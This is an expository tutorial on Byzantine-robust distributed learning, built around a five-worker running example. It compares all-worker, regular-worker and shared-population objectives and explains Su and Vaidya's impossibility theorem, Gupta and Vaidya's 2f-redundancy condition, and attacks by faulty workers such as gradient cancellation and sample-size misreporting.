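# What a distributed learner should optimise when some workers are Byzantine

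## The setting: a server, its workers and arbitrary faults

Distributed learning means training one machine-learning model on many computers at once. The workers are the computers that hold the data. A central computer, the server, sends them the current model, collects a correction from each and combines the corrections to improve the model. When the data never leave their owners' machines, this is usually called federated learning. Some workers may send wrong corrections because they have broken down or been taken over, and the server has no list of them. Byzantine-robust learning is the study of how to train a useful model despite these workers. Most of its literature concerns ways of combining the corrections. A more basic question is what the learner should minimise when some of the losses belong to workers that nobody can trust.

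Training of this kind is in use in 2026. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes a service in which each hospital trains on its own patients' records and a cloud in Germany combines the resulting parameters. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet with no approved list of participants. They rescaled each contribution so that no single one could dominate the average.

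### One round of training

Write x for the model, which is just a list of numbers (its parameters). Worker i has a local loss L_i(x), the expected loss of model x on that worker's data:

L_i(x) = E[ℓ(x, ξ_i)]

Here ξ_i is a data point drawn at random from worker i's data, and ℓ measures how badly the model does on it. The gradient of L_i at x is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. It points the way the loss rises fastest, so a small enough step the opposite way lowers the loss. An exact gradient would require a pass through all of the worker's data. In practice the worker uses a small random sample, a mini-batch, and gets an estimate that is right on average but noisy. That is the "stochastic" in distributed stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeats the following round many times:

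1. The server sends the current model x to all n workers.
2. Each worker draws a mini-batch and computes its gradient estimate g_i at x.
3. Each worker sends g_i to the server.
4. The server updates the model: x ← x − γ · (g_1 + … + g_n)/n, where γ is the step size.

*RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) uses a sum instead of the average in the last step. The sum is n times the average, and dividing the step size by n cancels the difference.

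In a small example, five workers train a model that is a single number x. Each worker's loss has the form ½(x − a)², which is zero at x = a and has gradient x − a. Four workers follow the protocol, and their values of a are 0, 2, 4 and 6. The sum of their losses is smallest at the mean of those values, 3, where it equals ½(9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 10.

We leave the fifth worker out for now and start at x = 0 with γ = ½. The four gradients are 0, −2, −4 and −6, their average is −3, and the model moves to 1.5. The next rounds take it to 2.25 and 2.625, halving the distance to 3 each time. Because there is no mini-batch noise here and the server already has x, a worker that sends x − a has in effect reported its a. It's simpler to discuss these reports than the gradients. Repeatedly averaging the gradients brings the model to the average of the reports.

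### What a Byzantine worker may do

A regular worker follows the protocol, while a Byzantine worker may send anything. The standard assumption is that at most f of the n workers are Byzantine. In the example, n is 5, f is 1, and the fifth worker is Byzantine.

The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues about generals who must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors. A Byzantine fault doesn't have to be malicious, however. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) lists software bugs, hardware defects and lost messages as causes, alongside hacked machines. It also includes data poisoning, because a machine that computes its gradient correctly on maliciously labelled data can do the same sort of damage.

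*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) allows a Byzantine worker's messages to depend in any way on the number of workers, every data sample in the system, the programs that the server and the workers run, and even the random numbers the server draws. Byzantine workers can also collude. The only thing they cannot do is tamper with the data stored on the workers.

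Assuming arbitrary faults is very pessimistic, since a machine with a bad memory chip will rarely behave like a well-informed, colluding attacker. The argument for the assumption is that a guarantee against every possible behaviour also covers the mild ones. Liu (2021), in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, adds that the trusted parts of a system often can't predict what the faulty parts will do, so an assumption about their behaviour would be a guess.

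The model still requires some trust. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, assume a reliable server, which uses a zero vector whenever a worker sends nothing. Chen and colleagues assume that the server knows the bound f, arguing that an operator can estimate it from past failures, whereas Li and colleagues let it be unknown.

Papers also differ on whether the same workers stay Byzantine throughout. Chen and colleagues let an attacker pick a new set each round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, keep the set fixed and show that if it can change every round, no algorithm can converge to the exact optimum with noisy gradients. They also warn that one attacker could pose as many workers, and suggest registering all participants in advance. Registration suits a group of hospitals better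 than a training run open to anyone on the internet. In the running example, the fifth worker is Byzantine in every round.

### Why the plain average fails

Li and colleagues describe two attacks that a single Byzantine worker can use against distributed SGD. In the first, the worker sends an infinite gradient, which makes the sum infinite and the model useless after one step. A server could block this attack by rejecting any message that isn't a finite number.

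The second attack is harder to catch. The Byzantine worker sends the negative of the sum of everyone else's gradients, so the total is zero and the model stops moving. At x = 0 in the example, the regular gradients add up to −12, so the fifth worker sends 12 and the model stays at 0, where the regular workers' losses add up to 28 instead of 10. A message of 12 might look suspicious next to 0, −2, −4 and −6, but the attack can also begin later, when the model has reached 2.5. The regular gradients are then 2.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −3.5, which add up to −2. The fifth worker can now stop training short of 3 by sending 2, which doesn't stand out because it lies within the range of the regular gradients.

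The fifth worker can also report the same false a in every round. The table lists a few such reports and the point where plain averaging settles under each.

| Fifth worker's report | Where plain averaging settles | Sum of the four regular losses there |
|---|---|---|
| none (four workers only) | 3 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 |
| −12 | 0 | 28 |
| 8000 | 1602.4 | about 5.1 million |

The attacker can move the average by any amount, because each unit added to its report moves the average by a fifth of a unit, however extreme the report already is. The four regular reports sum to 12, so if the attacker wants the model to end at some number u, it can report 5u − 12.

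Blanchard and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose the server combines the workers' vectors V_1, …, V_n with any fixed non-zero weights λ_1, …, λ_n, and a Byzantine worker n wants the result to be a vector U. It sends

V_n = U/λ_n − (λ_1 V_1 + … + λ_{n−1} V_{n−1})/λ_n

and everything except U cancels. So a cleverer choice of weights is no defence. A weight of zero on the Byzantine worker would be one, but to set it the server would have to know which worker that is. Averaging a random subset of the messages doesn't help either, Chen and colleagues point out, because their attacker knows which subset the server will draw.

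An attacker needs the other workers' messages to hit an exact target, but not to ruin the model. If a stuck register reports 8000 every round, regardless of what the other workers send, the model still ends up at 1602.4. The failure of averaging therefore matters even to someone who finds an all-knowing attacker far-fetched.

### Telling an unusual worker from a faulty one

The obvious response is to ignore messages that differ sharply from the rest. Whether this works depends heavily on how similar the regular workers are.

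Suppose first that all four regular workers draw their data from the same source. Their reports then differ only through sampling noise and might be 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, so a report of 8 is plainly wrong. If the noise is too large to tell a faulty report from a regular one, each worker can use a bigger mini-batch, which brings the regular reports closer together.

In the actual example, the server receives 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The reports are evenly spaced, so the 8 is no further from its neighbour than any other report is, and the 0 is just as extreme. The regular workers differ here because their data differ, which is what heterogeneity means. Bigger mini-batches don't reduce these differences, because they only help each worker measure its own a more precisely. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients will send unusual gradients for as long as it does so. It is still a regular worker,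 because a regular worker only has to follow the protocol, and its data need not be typical.

Researchers haven't always drawn the line between faulty and healthy workers there. In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues listed biases in how data are distributed among the machines as one practical cause of Byzantine failures, along with stalled processes. A year later Li and colleagues treated it as normal in federated learning for healthy workers to hold different data, and built their method around this.

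Experiments suggest that mistaking regular workers with unusual data for faulty ones can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 20 workers with no attacker, making some digits much rarer than others. When every worker had the same mix of digits, a server that took the median of each coordinate instead of the mean reached 97.72% accuracy. When the mix differed between workers, the same rule reached only 80.36%, while plain averaging still reached 98.75%. According to the paper, accuracy that low corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. The median rule, meant to protect the model from outliers, had excluded regular workers only because they held the rare digits.

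An attacker can exploit this with the same paper's "mimic" attack, in which every Byzantine worker copies the messages of one regular worker. No test of the messages could expose the attack, because each message is a genuine gradient that a regular worker computed. The harm comes from counting one worker's data several times. With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25 and differing data, the median reached 64.27% and plain averaging 92.73%. Plain averaging is therefore not always the worst choice, but nothing bounds the damage to the average when an attacker sends a different message, such as 8000.

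Heterogeneity is still a problem. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) names it as the first of two major challenges in designing and analysing robust rules, because regular updates that naturally diverge are hard to separate from malicious ones. The second challenge is the noise from mini-batches.

### The objective and the algorithm

Papers in this field use "robust" to describe both objectives and algorithms, and often conflate the two. The objective is the function whose minimum counts as success, for instance the sum of the four regular losses. The algorithm is what the server does with the messages it gets, for instance averaging them or taking their median. Liu's survey separates the two by stating the problem first, then the conditions under which it can be solved, and then the methods. Other papers are easier to misread. For example, the "Byzantine resilience"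 of Blanchard and colleagues is a requirement on the algorithm, namely that the vector the server computes in a single round must point, on average, roughly the same way as the true gradient. Even if a server met this requirement in every round, it would still be open whose losses the final model should minimise.

The running example shows why the distinction matters. If the fifth worker reports 8, plain averaging takes the model to 4. If that worker's loss really is ½(x − 8)², then 4 exactly minimises the sum of all five losses, but it is 1 away from 3, the minimiser of the four regular losses. Switching to the median leaves the same error, since the median of the five reports is also 4. The median is still a real improvement on averaging, because it stays at 4 even when the fifth report is 8000.

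The server can't check any of this, because it has only five numbers and can't tell from them that the fifth is false. The sum of the regular losses is still well defined, and anyone who knows which workers are regular can write it down and find its minimum.

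## Deciding whose losses the objective counts

Papers in this field use three objectives, one of which is the sum of the four regular losses. When the workers' data differ, these objectives can have different minimisers.

The all-worker objective adds up the local losses of all n workers:

L_1(x) + L_2(x) + … + L_n(x)

The average of all workers' losses is the usual objective when no worker is Byzantine, and minimising it gives a model that does well on average across everyone's data. To minimise it, the server would need truthful gradients from every worker, including the Byzantine ones.

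The regular-worker objective keeps only the losses of the set R of regular workers:

Σ L_i(x), summed over the workers i in R

Minimising this objective should give a good model for the workers that follow the protocol, with no guarantee for the rest. The server receives truthful gradients from every worker that follows it, but it would have to know which gradients those are.

The shared-population objective is the expected loss on one common source of data, D:

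F(x) = E[ℓ(x, z)], with z drawn from D

No worker appears in this formula, because the workers are only a way of sampling from D. Optimising it should give good performance on new data from D, whoever holds the data. This requires knowing that the regular workers sample from D, which the server can't determine from their messages.

Suppose the fifth machine in the running example really holds data with a = 8. The all-worker objective is then smallest at 4 and the regular-worker objective at 3. If the new data come from a population centred on 5, the shared-population objective is smallest at 5. Dividing any of these sums by the number of workers in it does not change its minimiser, so papers use sums and averages interchangeably.

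### Why the server cannot pursue the all-worker objective

Li and colleagues first state an objective that includes every worker's loss, but they call it "meaningless" to solve because Byzantine workers can always withhold their local data, which prevents the learner from finding the optimum. They instead adopt the "less ambitious" goal of minimising the regular workers' losses.

Two runs of the example show how the argument works. The fifth machine's data have a = 8 in run A and a = 38 in run B, but it reports 8 in both. The four regular workers are the same in both runs, so the server receives the same messages in every round and ends with the same model. But the all-worker objective is smallest at 4 in run A and at (12 + 38)/5 = 10 in run B. These optima are 6 apart, so the server's model must be at least 3 away from the optimum in at least one run.

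Neither a better algorithm nor more rounds would help, because the messages are identical across the runs. The number 38 is also arbitrary. If the hidden data had a = 5008, the all-worker optimum would be at 1004, so the possible error has no upper limit. The regular-worker objective has its minimum at 3 in all these runs because it excludes the fifth loss.

Sending more information doesn't make the all-worker objective achievable either. In the algorithms in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015), every participant first broadcasts a complete description of its loss function, and if someone sends nothing usable, the others substitute a default function. The broadcast ensures that everybody receives the same function from the fifth machine, but it can't ensure that the function matches the machine's data, so the machine in run B can broadcast ½(x − 8)².

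"Meaningless" is a little too strong, though. The all-worker objective has a definite minimiser in each run, and someone who repaired the fifth machine afterwards could compute it. The two runs only show that no server can find it from the messages. "Less ambitious" also needs a caveat, because no algorithm can always achieve even the smaller goal of minimising the non-faulty participants' average loss. Su and Vaidya, who called this the "ideal goal", proved this result three years before Li and colleagues' paper.

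Later papers mostly repeat the argument in a sentence. Liu calls the all-worker goal impractical because the non-faulty participants may never learn anything about the faulty ones' losses. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) says that Byzantine workers make the goal "vacuous" and that the average loss of the honest workers is "more reasonable". *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) states that minimising the all-worker average is impossible and adopts the regular-worker average as the mainstream choice.

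Ruan and colleagues justify the same choice differently, arguing that the data held by Byzantine workers may be unreliable or adversarial. This is a reason to avoid the all-worker optimum even if the server could obtain it, but it doesn't apply to every Byzantine worker. If a hospital has excellent records and a broken network card, a designer would want to include its data, and the only obstacle is that the server can't access them.

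### A faulty worker with real data

In the two runs, the fifth worker can send anything. Many faults are more limited, so we should also check whether the argument holds for a worker that has real data and corrupts only its messages or labels.

The argument still holds when a machine has real data and only its messages are corrupted, as long as the corruption has no limit. In run B, the machine has real data, and something turns its 38 into an 8. If its report could never be more than 1 away from its true a, the average of the five reports would lie within 0.2 of the all-worker optimum, and the all-worker objective would be a sensible target. The argument therefore depends on faults being arbitrary.

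Corrupted labels are trickier. An attacker could, for example, replace the label y of every handwritten digit with 9 − y, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) do in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The worker then follows the protocol exactly, but on bad data. Say that the correct labels would give the fifth worker a = 3 and the corrupted ones give a = 8. "The fifth worker's loss" can now mean two things:

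- It can mean the loss on the data as stored, ½(x − 8)². The server receives truthful gradients of this loss, and plain averaging finds the all-worker optimum, 4. Nothing is hidden, so the argument of Li and colleagues fails here. But the wrong labels have pulled the optimum to 4, and the reason given by Ruan and colleagues for leaving this worker out applies in full.
- It can mean the loss on the correctly labelled data, ½(x − 3)². No message depends on the correct labels, so the two-run argument works just as before.

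The all-worker objective is a poor target on both readings, but it takes both reasons to show it.

A worker like this follows the protocol, so it is hard to say whether it is "regular". Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, count it as corrupted. They describe the field's standard assumption as being that an honest worker follows the algorithm and all of its data points are correctly sampled. Under that assumption, a hospital with swapped labels is not regular, but the server can't distinguish it from a regular one with unusual data, a difficulty that *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) also notes. The regular-worker objective therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as correct data for each worker.

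Excluding a whole worker wastes good data if only a few of its points are bad. Suppose the fifth worker has ten points, nine correct ones at 7 and a mislabelled one at 17, and reports their average, 8. In one part of their paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues keep partly poisoned workers in the objective and define each one's loss over its clean points only. The fifth worker then has a = 7, and the sum of the five losses is smallest at 3.8, compared with 3 if the objective drops the worker.

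This version is possible because at most b of the m points on a worker are bad and the worker itself aggregates its data robustly. Here the median of its ten points would be enough to give 7. The bad points add an error proportional to b/m. Up to f workers may still have only bad data, and the objective leaves them out.

### When all the data come from one source

The choice of objective matters much less if every worker draws its data from the same source D. Each local loss L_i then equals F, so the all-worker objective is n times F, the regular-worker objective is F times the number of regular workers, and all three objectives have the same minimiser. The two-run argument no longer works, because it requires the fifth machine's data to have a = 8 in one run and a = 38 in the other, and the data can now come from only one distribution.

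If the server could identify which workers to exclude, leaving them out would only reduce the sample size. If five workers hold equal amounts of data, dropping one leaves four fifths of the data, and the standard error of an estimated mean grows by a factor of √(5/4), or about 12%. Collecting 25% more data on the other four workers would offset that increase.

The server doesn't know, however, and Yin and colleagues worked out what that costs. In their setting each of n workers holds m independent data points from D, a fraction α of the workers is Byzantine, and the goal is to minimise F. (Their paper uses the letters n and m the other way round.) For strongly convex losses, meaning losses that curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, the best possible distance between the learned model and the true minimiser is of order

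α/√m + 1/√(nm)

The formula leaves out constants, logarithms and the effect of the number of parameters. A worker with m data points has a typical sampling error of 1/√m. Averaging over n workers divides that error by √n, which gives the second term, the ordinary error of learning from nm data points. The first term is the bias that Byzantine workers can add, which is a fraction α of one worker's sampling error.

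Suppose 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine and each worker has 10,000 data points. Ignoring constants, the second term, which is the ordinary error, is 1/√1,000,000 = 0.001. If the server could drop the right ten workers, the error would rise by about 5%, to 0.00105. Because it can't, the first term adds 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001, which doubles the total. With 10,000 workers, a tenth of them still Byzantine, the second term falls to 0.0001 while the first stays at 0.001. Adding workers therefore eventually stops helping, whereas adding data to each worker reduces both terms. The first term is larger when the number of Byzantine workers exceeds the square root of the total number of workers.

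No algorithm can avoid the first term. Yin and colleagues prove this for a simple task, estimating the mean of a normal distribution, in a version of the setting where each worker is Byzantine with probability α. Roughly, the regular workers' estimates scatter around the true mean with a spread of 1/√m. If the true mean shifted by a fraction α of that spread, the Byzantine workers could hide the shift by changing only about a fraction α of the estimates.

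Two of their algorithms reach this limit or come close. The trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. It reaches the limit, but the server has to know an upper bound on α. The coordinate-wise median doesn't need that bound and works under milder assumptions about extreme gradients. It has an additional error of order 1/m, which is harmless when each worker has at least about as many data points as there are workers.

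This early result depends on the identical distributions. Both terms go to zero as m grows, so enough data would make the Byzantine workers almost irrelevant, but this isn't true when the regular workers' data differ. The objectives can still agree under a weaker condition, because different losses can share a minimiser. Ruan and colleagues give the example of over-parameterised models, which have enough parameters for one model to fit every worker's data.

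### What exclusion costs when the data differ

Let five machines hold data with a = 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and let any one of them be the Byzantine one. The all-worker objective is smallest at 4 whichever machine fails. The minimiser of the regular-worker objective depends on the failure:

| Data of the Byzantine machine | Minimiser of the other four losses |
|---|---|
| a = 0 | 5 |
| a = 2 | 4.5 |
| a = 4 | 4 |
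| a = 6 | 3.5 |
| a = 8 | 3 |

A model that reaches the point in the right-hand column counts as a perfect result. If the machine with a = 8 fails, that point is 3, where the machine's own loss is 12.5, compared with 8 at the all-worker optimum.

When the objective counts only regular workers, information found only in the excluded workers' data is lost. If one hospital in a group treats a rare disease and its machine is Byzantine, a model that has learned nothing about the disease can still minimise the regular-worker objective exactly. Li and colleagues run a test on handwritten digits in which whole digit classes disappear along with the excluded workers. Less information is lost if a regular worker has similar data, so it matters who else holds a given kind of data as well as how many workers fail.

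This is a real drawback, but it isn't a good reason to return to the all-worker objective. The missing disease would count as an error under that objective, but the server still couldn't correct it because the records never arrived. The people running the system would have to repair the machine or find another hospital with such patients. If they get the records later, they can also test the model on them separately.

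The division between honest and Byzantine workers can also decide who gets other protections, such as privacy. Xiang and colleagues combine robustness with differential privacy, which here means that what the server publishes should look almost the same if one client's entire dataset were replaced. Their definition covers only replacements among the honest clients. That is reasonable, because a compromised machine could leak its own data anyway, but it means that a hospital with a compromised machine gets no privacy guarantee, in addition to having its loss left out of the objective.

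### Equal weights or weights by dataset size

After choosing whose losses to include, the designer has to decide how much each worker counts. The formulas so far give every worker the same weight. Standard federated learning instead weights each worker by the size of its dataset, so every data point counts equally.

Weighting workers by the size of their datasets can move the minimum a long way. If the four regular workers hold 100, 100, 100 and 700 data points and have a = 0, 2, 4 and 6 as before, the size-weighted objective is smallest at 4.8, while the equally weighted one is smallest at 3. The choice depends on whether the model should serve each hospital equally well, which calls for equal weights, or each patient equally well, which calls for size weights.

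However, attackers can manipulate size weights. *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies*, a 2020 survey, points out that a client sends the server its number of samples along with its model, and can alter both. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls misreporting the number of samples a weight attack. Attackers with normal amounts of data can claim to have far more, or attackers with very little data can claim a normal amount.

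Suppose all five workers hold 100 data points and the fifth reports a = 8. With honest sizes, the weighted average is 4. If the fifth worker claims 9,600 points, it gets 96% of the weight and the average rises to 7.8. A defence that examines only the updates would not detect this, because 8 is still an unremarkable report. In the other form of the attack, a worker with a single data point claims 100, which raises its weight from about 0.25% to 20%.

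The false size makes it harder for the server to minimise the size-weighted regular-worker objective, because the server has to use the sizes it receives. The objective itself doesn't change, since it contains only regular workers and their true sizes. Limiting the size that any worker may claim would reduce the damage, and checking the datasets independently would be better still. Without either, equal weights are the safer choice. Allouah, Farhadkhani, Ruan, Xiang and their colleagues all use equal weights. The two weightings agree in the setting of Yin and colleagues because every worker holds the same number of points.

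### Judging a model by an objective the server cannot compute

Robustness isn't a sufficient goal. A server that ignored all messages and always returned zero would be immune to Byzantine workers, as Yin and colleagues remark, but it wouldn't learn anything. The regular-worker objective measures how bad such a model is.

Allouah and colleagues do this with a definition they call (f, ε)-resilience. Write L_R for the average loss of the regular workers. An algorithm is (f, ε)-resilient if, despite f Byzantine workers that it can't identify, it returns a model x̂ with

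L_R(x̂) − min L_R ≤ ε

In the example, the smallest average regular loss is 10/4 = 2.5, at x = 3. The server that always returns zero has an average regular loss of 28/4 = 7, so its excess is 4.5. When the fifth worker reports 8, the median ends at 4, where the average regular loss is 12/4 = 3 and the excess is only 0.5. For neural networks, whose losses have many local minima, finding the overall minimum is usually infeasible even without Byzantine workers. Allouah and colleagues instead ask for a model at which the gradient of L_R is close to zero.

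The server can't compute any of these excesses. It could request each worker's loss at x = 4, and the regular ones would return 8, 2, 0 and 2. The fifth could return anything, and the server wouldn't know which four values to average. Researchers can compute the excess in an experiment because they choose the Byzantine workers. In a proof, the bound has to hold whichever workers are Byzantine, so nobody has to identify them. In a real deployment, the excess stays unknown unless someone later finds out which machines were faulty and gets truthful losses from the others.

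The regular workers' finite datasets add another gap. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) takes the regular workers' expected loss as the goal and approximates it by the average loss on the data they hold. Its total error has two parts: how far the algorithm is from minimising the loss on the stored data, and how much that loss differs from the loss on new data. Work on robust learning has mostly studied only the first part. A model could therefore have zero excess loss on the records of every regular hospital and still do worse on those hospitals' next patients.

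## Checking whether the regular-worker objective can be solved exactly

In general, no algorithm can guarantee that the server reaches the regular-worker optimum, because the server can't identify which losses to leave out. Being unable to measure its distance from that optimum would not by itself rule out reaching it every time.

### Five optima that fit the same reports

In the running example, the server receives the reports 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and we know that at most one is false. The table of excluded machines shows that the regular optimum is 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5 or 3, depending on which report is false.

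The right answer is 3, because the fifth worker is Byzantine. But the same five numbers would arrive if the first worker were Byzantine instead, and then the right answer would be 5. The best single answer is 4, which is wrong by 1 in both cases, because any other number is more than 1 away from at least one of them.

Picking a candidate at random doesn't help. The server would use the same probabilities in all five situations, so in at least one of them it would be right no more than a fifth of the time. The average distances from its answer to 3 and to 5 would also add up to at least 2, so its average error would be at least 1 in at least one of those two situations.

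### Su and Vaidya's impossibility theorem

Su and Vaidya proved in 2015 that this difficulty extends beyond the example. In their setting, n workers exchange messages directly, without a server, and must all settle on the same model x, which is a single number. Each local loss is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as x grows, and has a continuous derivative and a non-empty, bounded set of minimisers. They show in Theorem 1 that if f is at least 1, no algorithm can minimise the average regular loss for every choice of such losses and every behaviour of the Byzantine workers.

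The impossibility is more significant because these assumptions describe an easy problem. An algorithm for models with millions of parameters would also have to handle one-parameter problems, so Liu concludes that the goal cannot be achieved in general for those models either.

The proof gives worker 1 the loss (x + 1)², worker n the loss (x − 1)², and every worker i in between the loss x² + i. These losses have their minima at −1, 1 and 0, and the added constant i makes no difference. The argument then compares two runs:

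1. In run A, worker n is Byzantine, but it follows the protocol as if (x − 1)² were its real loss.
2. In run B, worker 1 is Byzantine, and it follows the protocol with the loss (x + 1)².
3. The workers in between receive the same messages in both runs, so they must return the same x in both.
4. The minimiser of a sum of convex losses lies between the smallest and the largest of the individual minimisers, because outside that range all the slopes have the same sign and can't cancel. The answer must therefore lie between −1 and 0 in run A and between 0 and 1 in run B. Only 0 satisfies both.
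5. At 0, worker 1's loss has slope 2 and the losses in between have slope 0, so the regular losses in run A have a total slope of 2. In run B the total is −2. A minimum needs a total slope of zero, so 0 is wrong in both runs.

For five workers, the correct answers are −¼ in run A and ¼ in run B. The same proof works with a server if the server takes the place of the workers in between.

The Byzantine worker behaves correctly in both runs, so the server has nothing to detect. Including this worker would do no harm if its loss is genuine, but the regular-worker objective excludes it because an attacker could invent the same loss and send the same messages.

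The theorem only rules out exact solutions. The two optima in the proof are 2/(n − 1) apart, which is 0.02 for 101 workers, so the proof doesn't show that the error has to be large. The theorem also concerns algorithms that must work for every choice of convex losses, so an exact solution may still be possible if the regular workers' losses are related in the right way.

### The condition for an exact solution

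*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (Gupta, Doan and Vaidya, 2020) uses the term "exact fault-tolerance" for reaching a minimiser of the total regular loss despite up to f Byzantine workers. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) left open what the regular losses must have in common for this, and *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2020) answered the question.

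Their condition is 2f-redundancy. Write argmin for the set of points where a function is smallest, and R for the set of regular workers. The regular losses are 2f-redundant if, for every group S of at least n − 2f regular workers,

argmin Σ L_i(x), summed over i in S = argmin Σ L_i(x), summed over i in R

The number n − 2f arises because only n − f workers are guaranteed to be regular. If the server selects n − f workers, up to f of them may be Byzantine, which leaves as few as n − 2f regular ones to determine the answer.

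In the running example, n − 2f is 3. The regular workers with a = 0, 2 and 4 have their joint optimum at 2, and those with a = 2, 4 and 6 have theirs at 4. For redundancy, both would have to equal 3, the optimum of all four regular workers, so the example isn't redundant.

Gupta and Vaidya prove that an exact solution is possible if and only if the losses are 2f-redundant. They assume that fewer than half the workers may be Byzantine, that the losses are convex and differentiable, and that the total loss of any group of workers has a finite minimiser.

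Redundancy is a demanding condition because it forces the regular workers to share a minimiser. Let x* be the regular optimum, and take two groups of n − 2f regular workers that differ in one member, worker i in one group and worker j in the other. Each group's gradients sum to zero at x*, so subtracting one sum from the other shows that workers i and j have the same gradient there. This holds for every pair, so all the regular gradients at x* are equal. Since they also sum to zero, each is zero, and x* therefore minimises every regular worker's own loss.

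An exact solution is possible only when the same solution is best for every regular worker. Any positive weights would then give the same optimum, so it wouldn't matter whether the objective counts each hospital or each patient equally.

### Why an exact solution requires redundancy

Gupta and Vaidya compare a run in which all n workers are regular with one in which worker i is Byzantine but sends exactly what it would have sent as a regular worker. The server receives the same messages in both runs, so it returns the same point. That point must minimise both the total loss of all n workers and the total without worker i. Both totals have zero gradient there, so their difference, which is worker i's gradient, is also zero. Repeating this for each worker shows that the point minimises every worker's loss, but no point does so for the losses centred on 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

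But a shared minimiser isn't enough by itself. Suppose three of five workers have losses that are zero between 2 and 4 and rise outside that range, while the fourth has the loss ½(x − 2)² and the fifth ½(x − 4)². The only minimiser the regular workers share is 2 if the fifth worker is Byzantine, and 4 if the fourth is. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so the best it can do is answer 3, which is wrong by 1 either way.

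Redundancy rules this case out because the three flat losses belong to n − 2f regular workers, and their minimisers run from 2 to 4 instead of being the single point that minimises the total loss of all four regular workers. More generally, suppose a point y minimises the total loss of some n − 2f regular workers but not that of the other f. Then f Byzantine workers can report that y is best, leaving the server with f workers whose reports favour y and f whose reports oppose it.

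At least f + 1 regular workers must therefore hold any information that the answer depends on, so that their reports outnumber f false ones. If a second ½(x − 2)² replaced one of the three flat losses, two reported losses would have their minimum at 2 and only one at 4, so the server could safely return 2.

The argument establishes necessity only for algorithms that learn about the losses solely from the workers. A server programmed to return 3 would solve the running example exactly, but it would fail if the data changed.

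### Why redundancy is enough

A slow but simple procedure shows why redundancy is also sufficient. Suppose every worker sends the server its complete loss function, which a Byzantine worker may invent. The server then does the following:

1. It lists every group of n − f workers.
2. For each group, it checks whether every subgroup of n − 2f workers has the same minimisers as the whole group.
3. It returns a minimiser of any group that passes.

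At least one group passes, because any group of n − f regular workers does. A group that passes may include up to f Byzantine workers, so it has at least n − 2f regular ones. These regular workers have the same minimisers as their group, by the check, and the same minimisers as all the regular workers, by redundancy. The returned point therefore minimises the regular-worker objective, even if the server never identifies the Byzantine workers.

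If the four regular workers all report 3 and the fifth reports 8, the group of four 3s passes. A group with three 3s and the 8 fails because its subgroups have different optima, 3 and about 4.67. If the five workers report 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, no group passes.

The server can use this check to disprove redundancy but not to confirm it. If no group passes, redundancy must be false, since the regular workers would have passed if it held. But suppose the regular workers report 3, 3, 3 and 5 and the Byzantine worker reports 3. The four workers that reported 3 pass, so the server returns 3, although the regular optimum is 3.5. A designer therefore has to justify redundancy from knowledge of where the data come from.

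The procedure is also too slow for most purposes. With 100 workers and f = 10, there are about 17 trillion groups to check, and each check requires exact minimisers, which we usually can't find for a neural network.

Gupta and colleagues offer a much faster algorithm for workers that communicate directly. Each worker keeps its own estimate of the best model and discards the f received estimates farthest from its own. It then moves towards the rest and finally jumps to the nearest minimiser of its own loss. The jump is safe because, under redundancy, the regular optimum is one of those minimisers. The regular workers' estimates converge to the exact optimum if

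f/(n − f) < (√(1 + λ/μ) − 1)²

where λ is the least curvature of the average regular loss and μ limits how fast any regular worker's gradient can change. Under redundancy λ is never larger than μ, so the right-hand side is at most about 0.17. The guarantee therefore covers at best about one Byzantine worker in seven, although redundancy makes an exact solution possible for any number below half. It is weaker still for losses that are much flatter in some directions than in others. If λ/μ is 0.1, there must be more than 400 workers to cover a single Byzantine one.

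### When the losses are redundant

Gupta and colleagues say that redundancy occurs naturally in many applications, such as distributed sensing and learning from identically distributed data. This is plausible when several sensors observe the same object, but much less plausible for hospitals with different patients.

When regular workers draw their data from the same distribution, they have the same local loss, so any group of them has the same minimisers. They can only estimate that loss from finite datasets, which is why Yin and colleagues' lower bound on the error is above zero even in this favourable case.

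**Duplicated data.** A server that distributes the data itself can create redundancy. Liu describes Draco, a method in which the server gives the same samples to r workers and recovers the correct gradients despite up to (r − 1)/2 Byzantine workers. Tolerating f Byzantine workers therefore takes 2f + 1 copies of each sample.

Suppose the server has five blocks of data with a = 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 and gives each block to three workers, at most one of whom is Byzantine. Losses still differ between blocks, but redundancy holds within each block. The server can therefore use a majority vote to recover the correct gradient for every block and reach 4, the optimum for all the data. This takes 15 gradient computations per round instead of five.

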